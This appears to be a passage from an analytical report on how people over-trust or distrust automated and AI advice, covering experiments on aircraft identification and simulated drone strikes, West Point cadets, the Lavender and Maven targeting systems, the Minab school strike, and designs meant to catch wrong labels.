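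After giving a first answer, respondents usually received advice and could change their minds. The survey presented the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect. In a few rounds, respondents received no advice and could not change their answer.

Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it must have contradicted the first answer in about half of those rounds. Even if every change followed a contradiction, respondents changed their answers slightly less than half the time when the advice contradicted them. The description of the adviser had little effect. Calling the AI extensively tested raised the rate of changes by less than two percentage points, while the harder rounds raised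 it by 3.5.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that the probability of changing an answer after AI advice rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased. They scored each respondent's background from 0 to 1 on a mixture of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated probability was 20% at the bottom of the scale, rose to 25%, and fell to 16% at the top. This fit their expectation that people with no background would distrust AI, people with a little would trust it too much, and people with a lot would rely on it about the right amount. That pattern is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners are overconfident because they are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge.

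The fall at the top is smaller than it looks. The statistical model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of changing an answer divided by the chance of keeping it. For a background score b, the model adds

1.289b − 1.547b²

to the log-odds. The sum is largest when b is about 0.42, which gives the 25%. The 16% corresponds to a score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.9, where the same equation gives about 19%. The respondents who knew most about AI therefore changed their answers about as often as those who knew least.

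Some changes of answer also corrected errors, so a change was not necessarily a mistake. In the five practice rounds, which had no time limit, respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to listen to any adviser who might be better at it. Respondents seem to have understood this to some extent, since those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

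The direction of the changes is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among respondents who had done poorly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared changes that fixed a mistake with changes that introduced one. The share that fixed a mistake rose from about 50% among people with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. The more knowledgeable respondents were better at choosing which advice to accept, which matters more than how much they accepted.

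### Drone strikes on the advice of a random robot

Participants deferred to the automated advice much more often in an experiment about killing. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 students at a Californian university and 423 Americans recruited online decide whether to fire missiles from a simulated drone. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so participants couldn't protect civilians by refusing to fire.

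In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial photographs, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant had to recall the symbol and say how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire. When the robot introduced itself, it had said that it could process such images but could make mistakes. It disagreed in half the rounds, regardless of who was right.

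| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants' final answers were less accurate than chance, which was possible because there were only two options. If a participant's first answers were right 65% of the time in the rounds where the robot objected, switching every time would have left them right only 35% of the time.

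The robot's appearance made little difference. Students gave way about equally often to a life-sized humanoid in the room and to its projection on a screen. Online, people changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that showed its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid. How intelligent people thought the robot was mattered more. Online participants rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85.

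Given that belief, changing their answers was reasonable. Write p for the participant's chance of being right and r for the robot's. If their errors are unrelated, then when they disagree the robot is right with probability

r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)].

This is more than half whenever r is greater than p. Participants were on average only about 55% confident in their first answers, so an adviser slightly better than chance would have been worth following. Those who changed their answers had been less confident at first (about 49% among the students) than those who kept them (66%). Their mistake was to believe the robot was good at the task when they had almost no evidence that it was.

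Participants would have had difficulty working out in 12 rounds that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have done so because it disagreed with them so often. Nobody told participants which answers were correct, so they could judge the robot only by how often it disagreed. A student who was right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that was right 90% of the time in about four of the 12 rounds, compared with six for the random robot.

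The experiment therefore demonstrates over-acceptance well, but not automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues strictly define it. Participants could not look at the photograph's symbol again, so they could check the advice only against an uncertain memory. The crew that shot down the Tornado also had no good way to check the label they were given.

### West Point cadets and the public

The best evidence about military people comes from *What is Human in Judgment?*, which repeated the aircraft task with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. To count mistakes rather than changes of mind, it looked at the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a picture guide.

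Cadets changed a correct answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the researchers considered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

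The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The young members of the public made almost no distinction between the two. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was human or an AI.

It is harder to say why the cadets did better. The researchers point to military training and West Point's courses on AI, but they had no cadets without that training for comparison. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52%, and people who can identify an aircraft need advice less. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI. The adjustment doesn't account for nationality or for the three years between the surveys, when ChatGPT made many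 people familiar with AI's mistakes.

The adjusted analysis gives some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. They scored far higher than the public on AI background, but this score did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Neither did attitudes to AI, although the cadets were more sceptical than the public that AI is more accurate than people. The analysis might have missed an effect, because it looked for a steady rise or fall with AI background, whereas Horowitz and Kahn had found a rise followed by a fall. Still, general military training, selection by the academy or taking the task more seriously could explain the gap between the cadets and the public equally well.

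The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates what the experiment showed. Michael Horowitz, who worked on both aircraft studies, was more cautious. He told the site that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" and described the result as a sign of what training could achieve.

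Research on serving officers has mostly asked for their opinions. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that American service members doubted the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a comparably strong enemy. Their trust depended on a system's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and how it was regulated. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) draws on an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge invented systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters.

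Such surveys can show which systems officers would welcome, but they don't measure whether an officer checks a label. An officer who says in a survey that AI needs close supervision may still accept its advice when a decision is urgent. The Patriot battalion shot down the Hornet even after struggling with false tracks for weeks.

### Experience, crews, accountability and workload

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed much of the earlier research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it. They traced both automation bias and complacency to excessive trust. Jovchevski and colleagues summarize the review as finding that bias tends to be worse when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis,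 and when it doesn't show a confidence level for each case. Under the rules of engagement, Patriot's missile label amounted to a recommendation to fire, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it came with a measure of confidence.

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether experienced or inexperienced people are more at risk of relying too much on automation. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice from an AI made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The least experienced were the most likely to follow the wrong advice. But in Mosier's 1998 study of airline pilots, the more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems the automation had not flagged.

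These findings may reflect two effects of experience. A senior radiologist is better at judging a mammogram independently and so is harder to mislead. A senior pilot has spent thousands of hours with automation that nearly always worked, and has learned that watching it closely seldom makes a difference. Experience could make an air-defence operator harder to mislead or less watchful, depending on whether it came from judging difficult tracks or from watching a console on which little went wrong. Hawley makes a similar argument, that more hours of routine drill would not have made Patriot crews better at catching errors.

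Adding a second operator is less of a safeguard than it seems. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues compared pairs of students with students working alone. The pairs were just as likely to miss events that the aid had not flagged and to follow its wrong recommendations. Two people who rely on the same aid, such as two operators in a Patriot van, can share its mistakes, much as the two batteries reported the same false missile. A second operator would be more useful if they had a different source of information or were specifically assigned to look for evidence against the label.

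Making people answer for their decisions can reduce errors, but it doesn't always. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to account for their accuracy or overall performance. Mosier's study of pilots found no such benefit when the experimenters imposed accountability, but pilots who said they felt responsible for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it. The pilots may have had less room for improvement because airline pilots already feel more accountable than students in a laboratory.

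What people are accountable for also matters. A crew has a reason to look again if it is accountable for accuracy, but a reason to fire if it is accountable for letting a missile through. The Navy gave its captains a reason to fire when it punished the officers of the Stark but not those of the Vincennes.

Researchers agree that people are less likely to check automated advice when they are busy, but not that automation bias depends on workload. Most early studies gave people several tasks at once, and many researchers attributed the errors to divided attention. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found automation bias in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer in a scan or interpreting a heart trace. Reducing a crew's workload would therefore give them more time to check, but they might still not do so. The aircraft experiments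 can't separate the effects of workload and difficulty, because the harder rounds gave people less time and also hid more of the aircraft.

### Distrust after a visible mistake

People can also reject an algorithm's advice when it is better than the alternative, particularly after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for this tendency in 2015, in a series of forecasting experiments. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

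This is compatible with the evidence of excessive trust if people begin with high expectations and lower them too far once the machine fails. In a 2002 study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to predict how an automated system and a human assistant would perform, and found that people expected the system to perform well. Participants in the drone experiment never learned whether the robot had been right, so they saw no failures that might have lowered their expectations. Patriot crews before the war were in a similar position because warnings about test failures had not reached them.

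Echo Battery's officers, by contrast, disbelieved their screens the day after the Hornet was lost. They were right, but the experiments suggest that officers in their state of mind would also be more likely to dismiss a real missile. A single failure, even a terrible one, is poor evidence of how often a system fails. But a crew that has just learned of a serious software fault has better grounds for distrust than someone who has seen one bad forecast, and calling both "aversion" hides that difference.

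*What is Human in Judgment?* reports much higher rates of aversion than of automation bias. Members of the public rejected correct AI advice in 45.1% of rounds, and cadets did so in 44.4%. The researchers conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to take good advice.

The count behind this conclusion may be wrong. The paper describes selecting rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. But its total of 1,592 is close to the number of rounds with any AI advice, which would be about 1,580 if 702 people had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 45% of them. Only about half of those rounds should have involved a contradiction. The total for the cadets also matches the number of rounds with any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include people who were right at first, heard the AI agree, and sensibly kept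 their answer, and to treat them as having rejected good advice.

If so, the cadets may have used correct advice much better than the paper reports. About 258 of their 516 rounds would have had correct advice, and they kept their answer in 229 of those and changed it in 29. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, correct advice contradicted them only about 59 times, and they accepted about half of those corrections. Similarly, wrong advice contradicted them about 199 times, and they accepted it 20 times, or 10%. These figures are rough because the cadets were probably less accurate under time pressure than in practice. They still suggest that cadets could often tell a useful correction from a bad one, so the similar rates of "aversion" don't show that they were as stubborn as the public.

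Even a correct count would not reliably identify distrust, because someone who keeps their answer may distrust the algorithm or may just be confident. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two. A respondent who ignored every adviser would also have scored as having no automation bias, so low error rates after bad advice are reassuring only if the same people accept good advice when they need it.

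### From a survey to a missile crew

Horowitz and Kahn defended testing ordinary adults by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to identify aircraft differently. In the later comparison, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often on the same task, which undermines that argument. The public's error rate is therefore a poor estimate of a trained crew's. The cadets' rate isn't a reliable estimate either, because the experiments differ from each other and from air defence in ways that seem to matter a great deal.

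| Experiment | How often people accepted the advice | Could they check it? | Did they give their own answer first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, engine fire | 75% when it was wrong | Yes, on the instruments | No |
| Students, gauges | 65% when it was wrong | Yes, on the gauges | No |
| Students and online participants, drone strikes | 58% and 67% when it contradicted them | Only from memory | Yes |
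| Young members of the public, aircraft | 18% when it was wrong | Yes, with a picture guide | Yes |
| Cadets, aircraft | 8% when it was wrong | Yes, with a picture guide | Yes |

The rates are low only in the experiment where people could check the advice and had already committed to an answer. The studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that these two features caused the low rates. But it is consistent with preliminary evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide for themselves first. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites that evidence, and itself found that wrong AI predictions sharply reduced people's accuracy at matching faces.

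A Patriot crew sees the label as soon as the track appears, before anyone has formed an opinion, and may have no time or data to check it. In this respect, the pilots and the drone participants resemble a missile crew more than the cadets do, although the cadets are the future soldiers.

The aircraft experiments also had an unrealistic error rate. The advice was wrong half the time, which no army would tolerate in a weapon. Real operators usually see long runs of correct output or long periods with no threat at all, and a review quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* found more bias when an aid was consistently accurate. A ten-round survey lasting about 12 minutes cannot reproduce these conditions, so it may underestimate how readily an operator accepts the rare wrong label.

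The lack of danger in these experiments could bias the results in either direction. The face-matching researchers point out that their participants faced no consequences for mistakes, so they had little reason to check the AI's predictions closely. Real stakes might make people more careful. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become warier of algorithms as decisions become more serious. In the drone experiment, participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that even imaginary victims made them hesitate to kill on a machine's advice.

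But the drone participants were not under attack. If a crew that believes a missile is coming hesitates, it risks its own lives and those of the people it is defending. The reluctance to kill that held back the students might have little effect in a control van, or the crew might be more reluctant to hold fire than to shoot. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and wasn't particularly stressful, and they recommend repeating the work with trained people in realistic conditions.

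Survey respondents also had no commander, and nobody had taught them to engage early or ordered them to treat an unidentified aircraft as an enemy. They could change their answers without explaining themselves. A crew member who accepts an automated label may be following procedure, and experiments on individuals cannot show how much of the behaviour comes from procedure. *What is Human in Judgment?* proposes team experiments to study what happens when standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants.

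The experiments are most useful for showing that wrong advice causes errors that similar people would not make alone. The comparisons with paper checklists, unaided students and people sorting cells without AI provide good evidence of this, which accident investigations can't provide. The experiments are much less useful for predicting how many crews out of 100 would fire on a false missile track.

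Researchers could get closer to that number with longer exercises. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with a human or robot assistant that helped them gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats. In an exercise of that length, researchers could include a few wrong threat labels, at a rate closer to a real system's, and record whether each cadet opened the data that contradicted those labels. This would show whether people still check in the third month, after the machine has been right for weeks.

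## AI target recommendations in Gaza and in US operations

Armies also use software to suggest which people and buildings to attack. Journalists and officials have described three of these tools in some detail: Lavender and Habsora, which Israel used in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, and the Maven Smart System, which the United States used in its 2026 war with Iran. All three are decision support systems, which recommend options or organise information but leave the formal decision to a person.

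### Labels built from accumulated records

A radar track follows something that is in the sky at that moment, so the crew soon finds out whether its label is right. The computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew near Camp Doha had waited, and after they fired, the wreckage showed what they had hit. A label such as "Hamas fighter" is inferred from months or years of records, which may include intercepted messages, informants' reports, aerial images and captured documents. No sensor can show directly whether a man belongs to an armed group, so an analyst may have to check the label against the same records that produced it. If the army kills him, he can't dispute the label, and a mistake may never be discovered.

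Buildings are easier to check, because a recent photograph can show a playground. But an army can destroy the wrong building without noticing. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that after a strike, American analysts first ask basic questions such as whether it hit and damaged the intended target. A missile that hits a school passes that test if the database lists the school as a barracks. Accurate strikes are therefore weak evidence that the labels are accurate. To measure the labels' accuracy, an army would have to thoroughly investigate each label in a sample, preferably with evidence that the software had not used.

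Time pressure also differs, since a Patriot crew has a minute or less before a real missile would arrive. There is no such deadline for striking a man asleep at home or a building that has stood for ten years, although there might be for a mobile launcher. Without that deadline, the time for review depends mostly on how many targets commanders want and how many reviewers they assign. The Guardian reported that Israel had used an AI database to identify 37,000 alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024). A hypothetical staff of 20, working eight hours a day, could review 37,000 names in less than two days at 20 seconds each. At half an hour each, the same staff would need almost four months, while a staff of 200 would need less than two weeks.

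### What intelligence officers said about Lavender

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published by +972 Magazine. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, whom the magazine identifies only by initials (+972 Magazine, 2024).

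According to these officers, the army gave sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring anyone to check thoroughly why the software had picked a person or to examine the raw intelligence. Longreads (2024) quotes one source who said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

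The officers did this knowing that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* also reports this figure. Lavender marked some people who had only a loose connection to armed groups and some who had none. If the 10% means that one marked person in ten was not a militant, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 mistakes. Checking that a target is male would catch few of them unless many were women. Suppose that 10 of every 100 marked people are mistakes, and that one of those 10 is a woman. Removing her leaves 9 mistakes among 99 people, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.1%.

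The Conversation distinguishes Lavender from two related tools. Habsora, Hebrew for "the gospel", identifies buildings and facilities that militants may be using, and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Where's Daddy? monitors people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home. Abraham's sources said the army usually attacked these people at home at night, with their families present. If Lavender marked someone wrongly, a strike could therefore kill a whole household that had no connection to Hamas.

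Abraham told GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that some of his anonymous sources are whistleblowers, while others speak openly because they think everything done in the war is justified. The second group has little motive to make the army look bad, which makes its testimony more credible. It is still hard to know how typical the six officers were. An analyst at RUSI, a British defence institute, at first thought it more likely that the software found patterns and humans created the targets. He later wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the reports on Lavender had challenged many assumptions, but that nobody could fully verify them without access to the systems. He concluded that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

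### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the report on the day it appeared. The Washington Times (2024) quoted a statement that the IDF "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the IDF also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

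The IDF (2024) published a longer explanation that June and last updated it in October 2026. It calls two claims "completely false": that AI systems autonomously select targets, and that the military uses them for strikes that violate international law. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups in Gaza. The military says it regularly updates the database and verifies the data. It also says that Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and that an analyst may not identify someone as a target only because that person is in it.

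Habsora, which the IDF first used in an operation in 2021, combines large data sets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to look into. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion before identifying the object as a target. The IDF says that neither tool produces new intelligence or orders a strike, and that both reduce mistakes by giving analysts more relevant and up-to-date information.

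The IDF describes three levels of human decision:

1. A trained analyst identifies the target under the Intelligence Directorate's standing procedure, which binds all intelligence officers.
2. An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification.
3. An operational commander, who is not the analyst, decides whether to strike after considering operational, legal, policy and humanitarian advice.

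The military must also weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage for each strike, not for a whole category of targets.

These rules contradict Abraham's sources if analysts always followed them. But the sources were describing practice early in the war, and a written procedure is weak evidence of what busy people did. The IDF gives no review times, error rate or count of rejected suggestions. Those figures would do much more to settle the dispute than further description of the rules. An earlier IDF statement, from November 2023, also acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". That is hard to reconcile with tools that merely help analysts look up information, although the military may have worded the statement loosely.

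Analysts must examine the sources behind a Habsora suggestion, but they need to consult others only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst who performs this required check by rereading the same intercepted call the software used may therefore repeat the software's mistake.

### Operator bias or wrongful use

Some scholars describe the reported use of Lavender as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Downey as an example of this view and disagree with it. In their view, automation bias requires contrary evidence that the operator could reasonably have consulted. To the extent that the reviewers had no time to verify a name or act on what they found, Jovchevski and colleagues count the resulting deaths as "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the software and place the fault with the institution that arranged the work.

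Much depends on whether commanders or the officers themselves set the 20-second review time. If commanders demanded so many approvals that nobody could take longer, Jovchevski and colleagues are right. If an officer could have spent ten minutes on a file but saw no need, the officer showed weak automation bias, because the raw intelligence was within reach. The reported facts fit either explanation. The army reportedly didn't require a thorough check, but that doesn't mean it prevented one, and the source spoke of the time they would "personally" devote to a target. But few armies would long tolerate an officer who regularly took half an hour per name, and so reviewed 16 in an eight-hour shift while colleagues approved more than 1,400.

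The known error rate supports the institutional reading. An officer who knows that one label in ten is wrong has no evidence against any particular label, so approving it does not show strong automation bias or a mistaken belief about the machine. Commanders who knew the rate and still approved the lists had accepted the errors as a consequence of using them.

The firing rule from the Patriot example shows how high a price. Let C_F now be the cost of killing someone wrongly marked, and C_M the cost of leaving a militant alive. At p = 0.9, attacking is the better choice only if C_F is less than nine times C_M. A strike on a home also carries a cost B for the relatives and neighbours it kills, whether or not the label is right. The condition becomes

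(1 − p) × C_F + B < p × C_M.

If B is greater than C_M, the strike is wrong even when the label is certain. An army that holds fire tonight can usually investigate tomorrow. People set the value of B and decide whether to forgo that investigation, and neither choice depends on the software.

*What is Human in Judgment?*, the study of West Point cadets, says the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Both the early reports and the study's explanation could be true, because commanders can set a low threshold and also leave reviewers little time. The study bases its doubt about the early reports on one later news report and gives no alternative figure for the length of a review.

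If the IDF's account is right, analysts had the time, training and duty to examine each suggestion. They would have no excuse for approving a wrong one unread, and operator bias would better explain any such error. Abraham's account suggests a more institutional cause. It does not establish malice, which would require evidence of commanders' intent. It also does not rule out over-acceptance by commanders, because whoever decided that a name on the list needed no further investigation was also trusting a machine's label, and probably had longer than 20 seconds to decide.

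### Maven and language models in American targeting

Project Maven began in 2017 as an experiment in finding objects in drone footage. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how it grew into a system that combines satellite images, other sensor data, intelligence about enemy forces, and the positions of friendly troops. Software scans the images for possible targets. When a user selects one, the system turns it into a targeting task, assesses the available weapons and presents a commander with options. Google was the first contractor but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. The data-analysis company Palantir now supplies most of the technology.

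Maven's main attraction is that it saves labour. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The comparison covers how fast and how well the two groups produced targets, but not how many people were left to question each target.

The military first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, according to Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. After the drone attack on Tower 22, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped identify threats. The Iraqi government said the strikes had also hit civilian sites, but nothing published shows whether the software had helped identify those sites as targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi,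 2026) examined earlier American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm. Harm rose when the military introduced it, but a change in how often or where the military attacked could also explain the rise.

Maven played a far larger part in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the American total at 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them.

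The first day's pace averaged one target every 86 seconds. This figure does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people worked at once and planners had selected some targets long before. But Maven did shorten the preparation. Officials told Bloomberg that staff used to spend hours listing proposed targets and assessing whether each one suited the operation, and now did much of this work in minutes.

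Language models are a recent addition to Maven. As of April 2026, Anthropic's Claude let users question Maven in ordinary language, according to Newsmax. The Pentagon was ending its use of Claude because Anthropic had insisted that the model not be used for fully automated strikes or for tracking US citizens. It was considering Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements. Maven had been finding targets for years without Claude, and The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven but did not directly create targets. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it calls Claude Maven's "brain".

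A language model could influence a decision by summarising the intelligence on a site. Errors in the summary would be harder to notice than a box drawn around the wrong truck in an image, because a false sentence can read as fluently as a true one and the reader would have to check the source documents. No public account traces a mistaken strike to such a summary.

Officials describe the human review in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives more detail about fixed targets, based on interviews with former military leaders. Central Command has compiled a list of these targets over decades, military lawyers scrutinise it, and reviewers recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The interviewees were describing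 how the process should work, not how long each review took in February 2026. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military was using these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard base. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. The school stood on land that once belonged to the base, and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military site.

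No public evidence shows that Maven or a language model recommended the school as a target. According to The New York Times, officers at Central Command created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Semafor's interviewees thought the compound had probably been on the old target list. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command would not comment on whether AI had a role. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the investigation's report until after the November elections, so the details below come mostly from anonymous officials.

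Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's account of the investigation, in which officials allege that some Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an omission error, failing to notice a problem because they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in them, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

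Unlike the Patriot crews, the American military had plenty of contrary evidence and years in which to use it.

| Evidence against the military label | Where it was | Why it did not stop the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing walls by 2017 and a painted playground by 2018 | Commercial satellite images | Targeting officials used imagery that did not show the school |
| Analysts' notes on the changes, from 2019 | A separate intelligence system | It had no connection to the main targeting database |
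| Changes that a surveillance tool had detected | Outside the main database | Nobody passed them to decision-makers |
| Warnings that the target data were years old | The target-development system | Senior officers approved the targets anyway |
| Specialist knowledge of civilian sites | Central Command's civilian-harm team | Cuts had left one person out of ten, and no member of the team reviewed the site |

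The fourth row is a less clear case of over-reliance. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify old data. A Greek version of the same report, sofokleous10.gr's *CNN* (2026), adds that a flagged site could go on the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Two of CNN's sources said that commanders had bypassed the warnings for expediency.

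Both reports may be true. Staff who prepared the list could have relied on the absence of a warning from Maven, while senior officers saw warnings in another part of the process and set them aside. Bloomberg's officials may also have blamed the software for not flagging something that people had been told. By CNN's account, the officers relied too little on a correct automated warning, which is closer to the switched-off alarm on the Stark than to automation bias.

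The institutional reading fits Minab better than Lavender, because more of the evidence concerns decisions made by people above the reviewers. The administration ordered a very large attack at short notice. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams that help commanders check whether a site is military and draw up lists of places not to strike. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the cut was 90%. Analysts sensibly updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first, but commanders could have left unchecked buildings off the first day's list, since a fixed compound would still have been there after someone had looked at a new photograph. The strongest argument for haste is that the people and equipment inside might have left once the war began, but this does not explain why nobody had looked in the preceding years.

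Some operator bias may remain. If staff believed that Maven would catch stale data when it had no such function, they trusted it too much, regardless of what their commanders did. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. It should catch some errors that reviewers miss, but it also gives staff a better reason to assume that the software has done the checking. It cannot help if senior officers approve flagged targets to save time.

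## Changes to displays, controls and training

Palantir's new function is one of many proposals for catching a wrong label before anyone acts on it. Most take up some of the crew's time, and some would make crews slower to fire at real missiles. A fair test of each must therefore count missed threats as well as mistaken shots.

### Consent instead of a veto

The simplest change is to the system's default when the operator does nothing. A veto design, such as Patriot's automatic mode, fires unless the operator stops it, while a consent design, such as the Army's later Weapon Safe control, waits for the operator's approval. Requiring consent protects friendly aircraft when the operator is distracted, undecided or unsure which mode the system is in, but it also lets missiles through at those times.

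Which design is better depends on the tracks that the crew fails to decide about in time. Write p for the share of those tracks that are missiles, with C_F and C_M again the costs of shooting a friend and sparing a missile. Consent spares all the undecided tracks, at an expected cost of p × C_M each. A veto design fires at all of them, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F each. The veto design is better only if

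p > C_F / (C_F + C_M),

which is the same threshold as for a single shot. Suppose, with invented figures, that the computer labels 100 tracks as missiles and the crew runs out of time to decide about 40 of them.

| Missiles among the 40 undecided tracks | Consent design | Veto design |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, in airspace full of friendly aircraft | 4 missiles get through | 36 friendly aircraft shot at |
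| 95%, in a mass missile attack | 38 missiles get through | 2 friendly aircraft shot at |

Nobody has published a count of the false tracks that crews rejected in Iraq in 2003, so the share they accepted is not publicly known.

Requiring the operator's consent also does little when the operator believes a wrong label, as in the Tornado case. Changing that belief requires changing what the screen shows.

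### Evidence or instructions

The best comparison of displays comes from research on aircraft icing. Ice can make either the wings or the tail stall, and pilots have trouble telling which. The difference matters because the usual recovery from a wing stall can make a tail stall worse. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar et al., 2002) describes a simulator experiment with two kinds of automated aid, a status display that showed where the ice was and a command display that showed how to respond.

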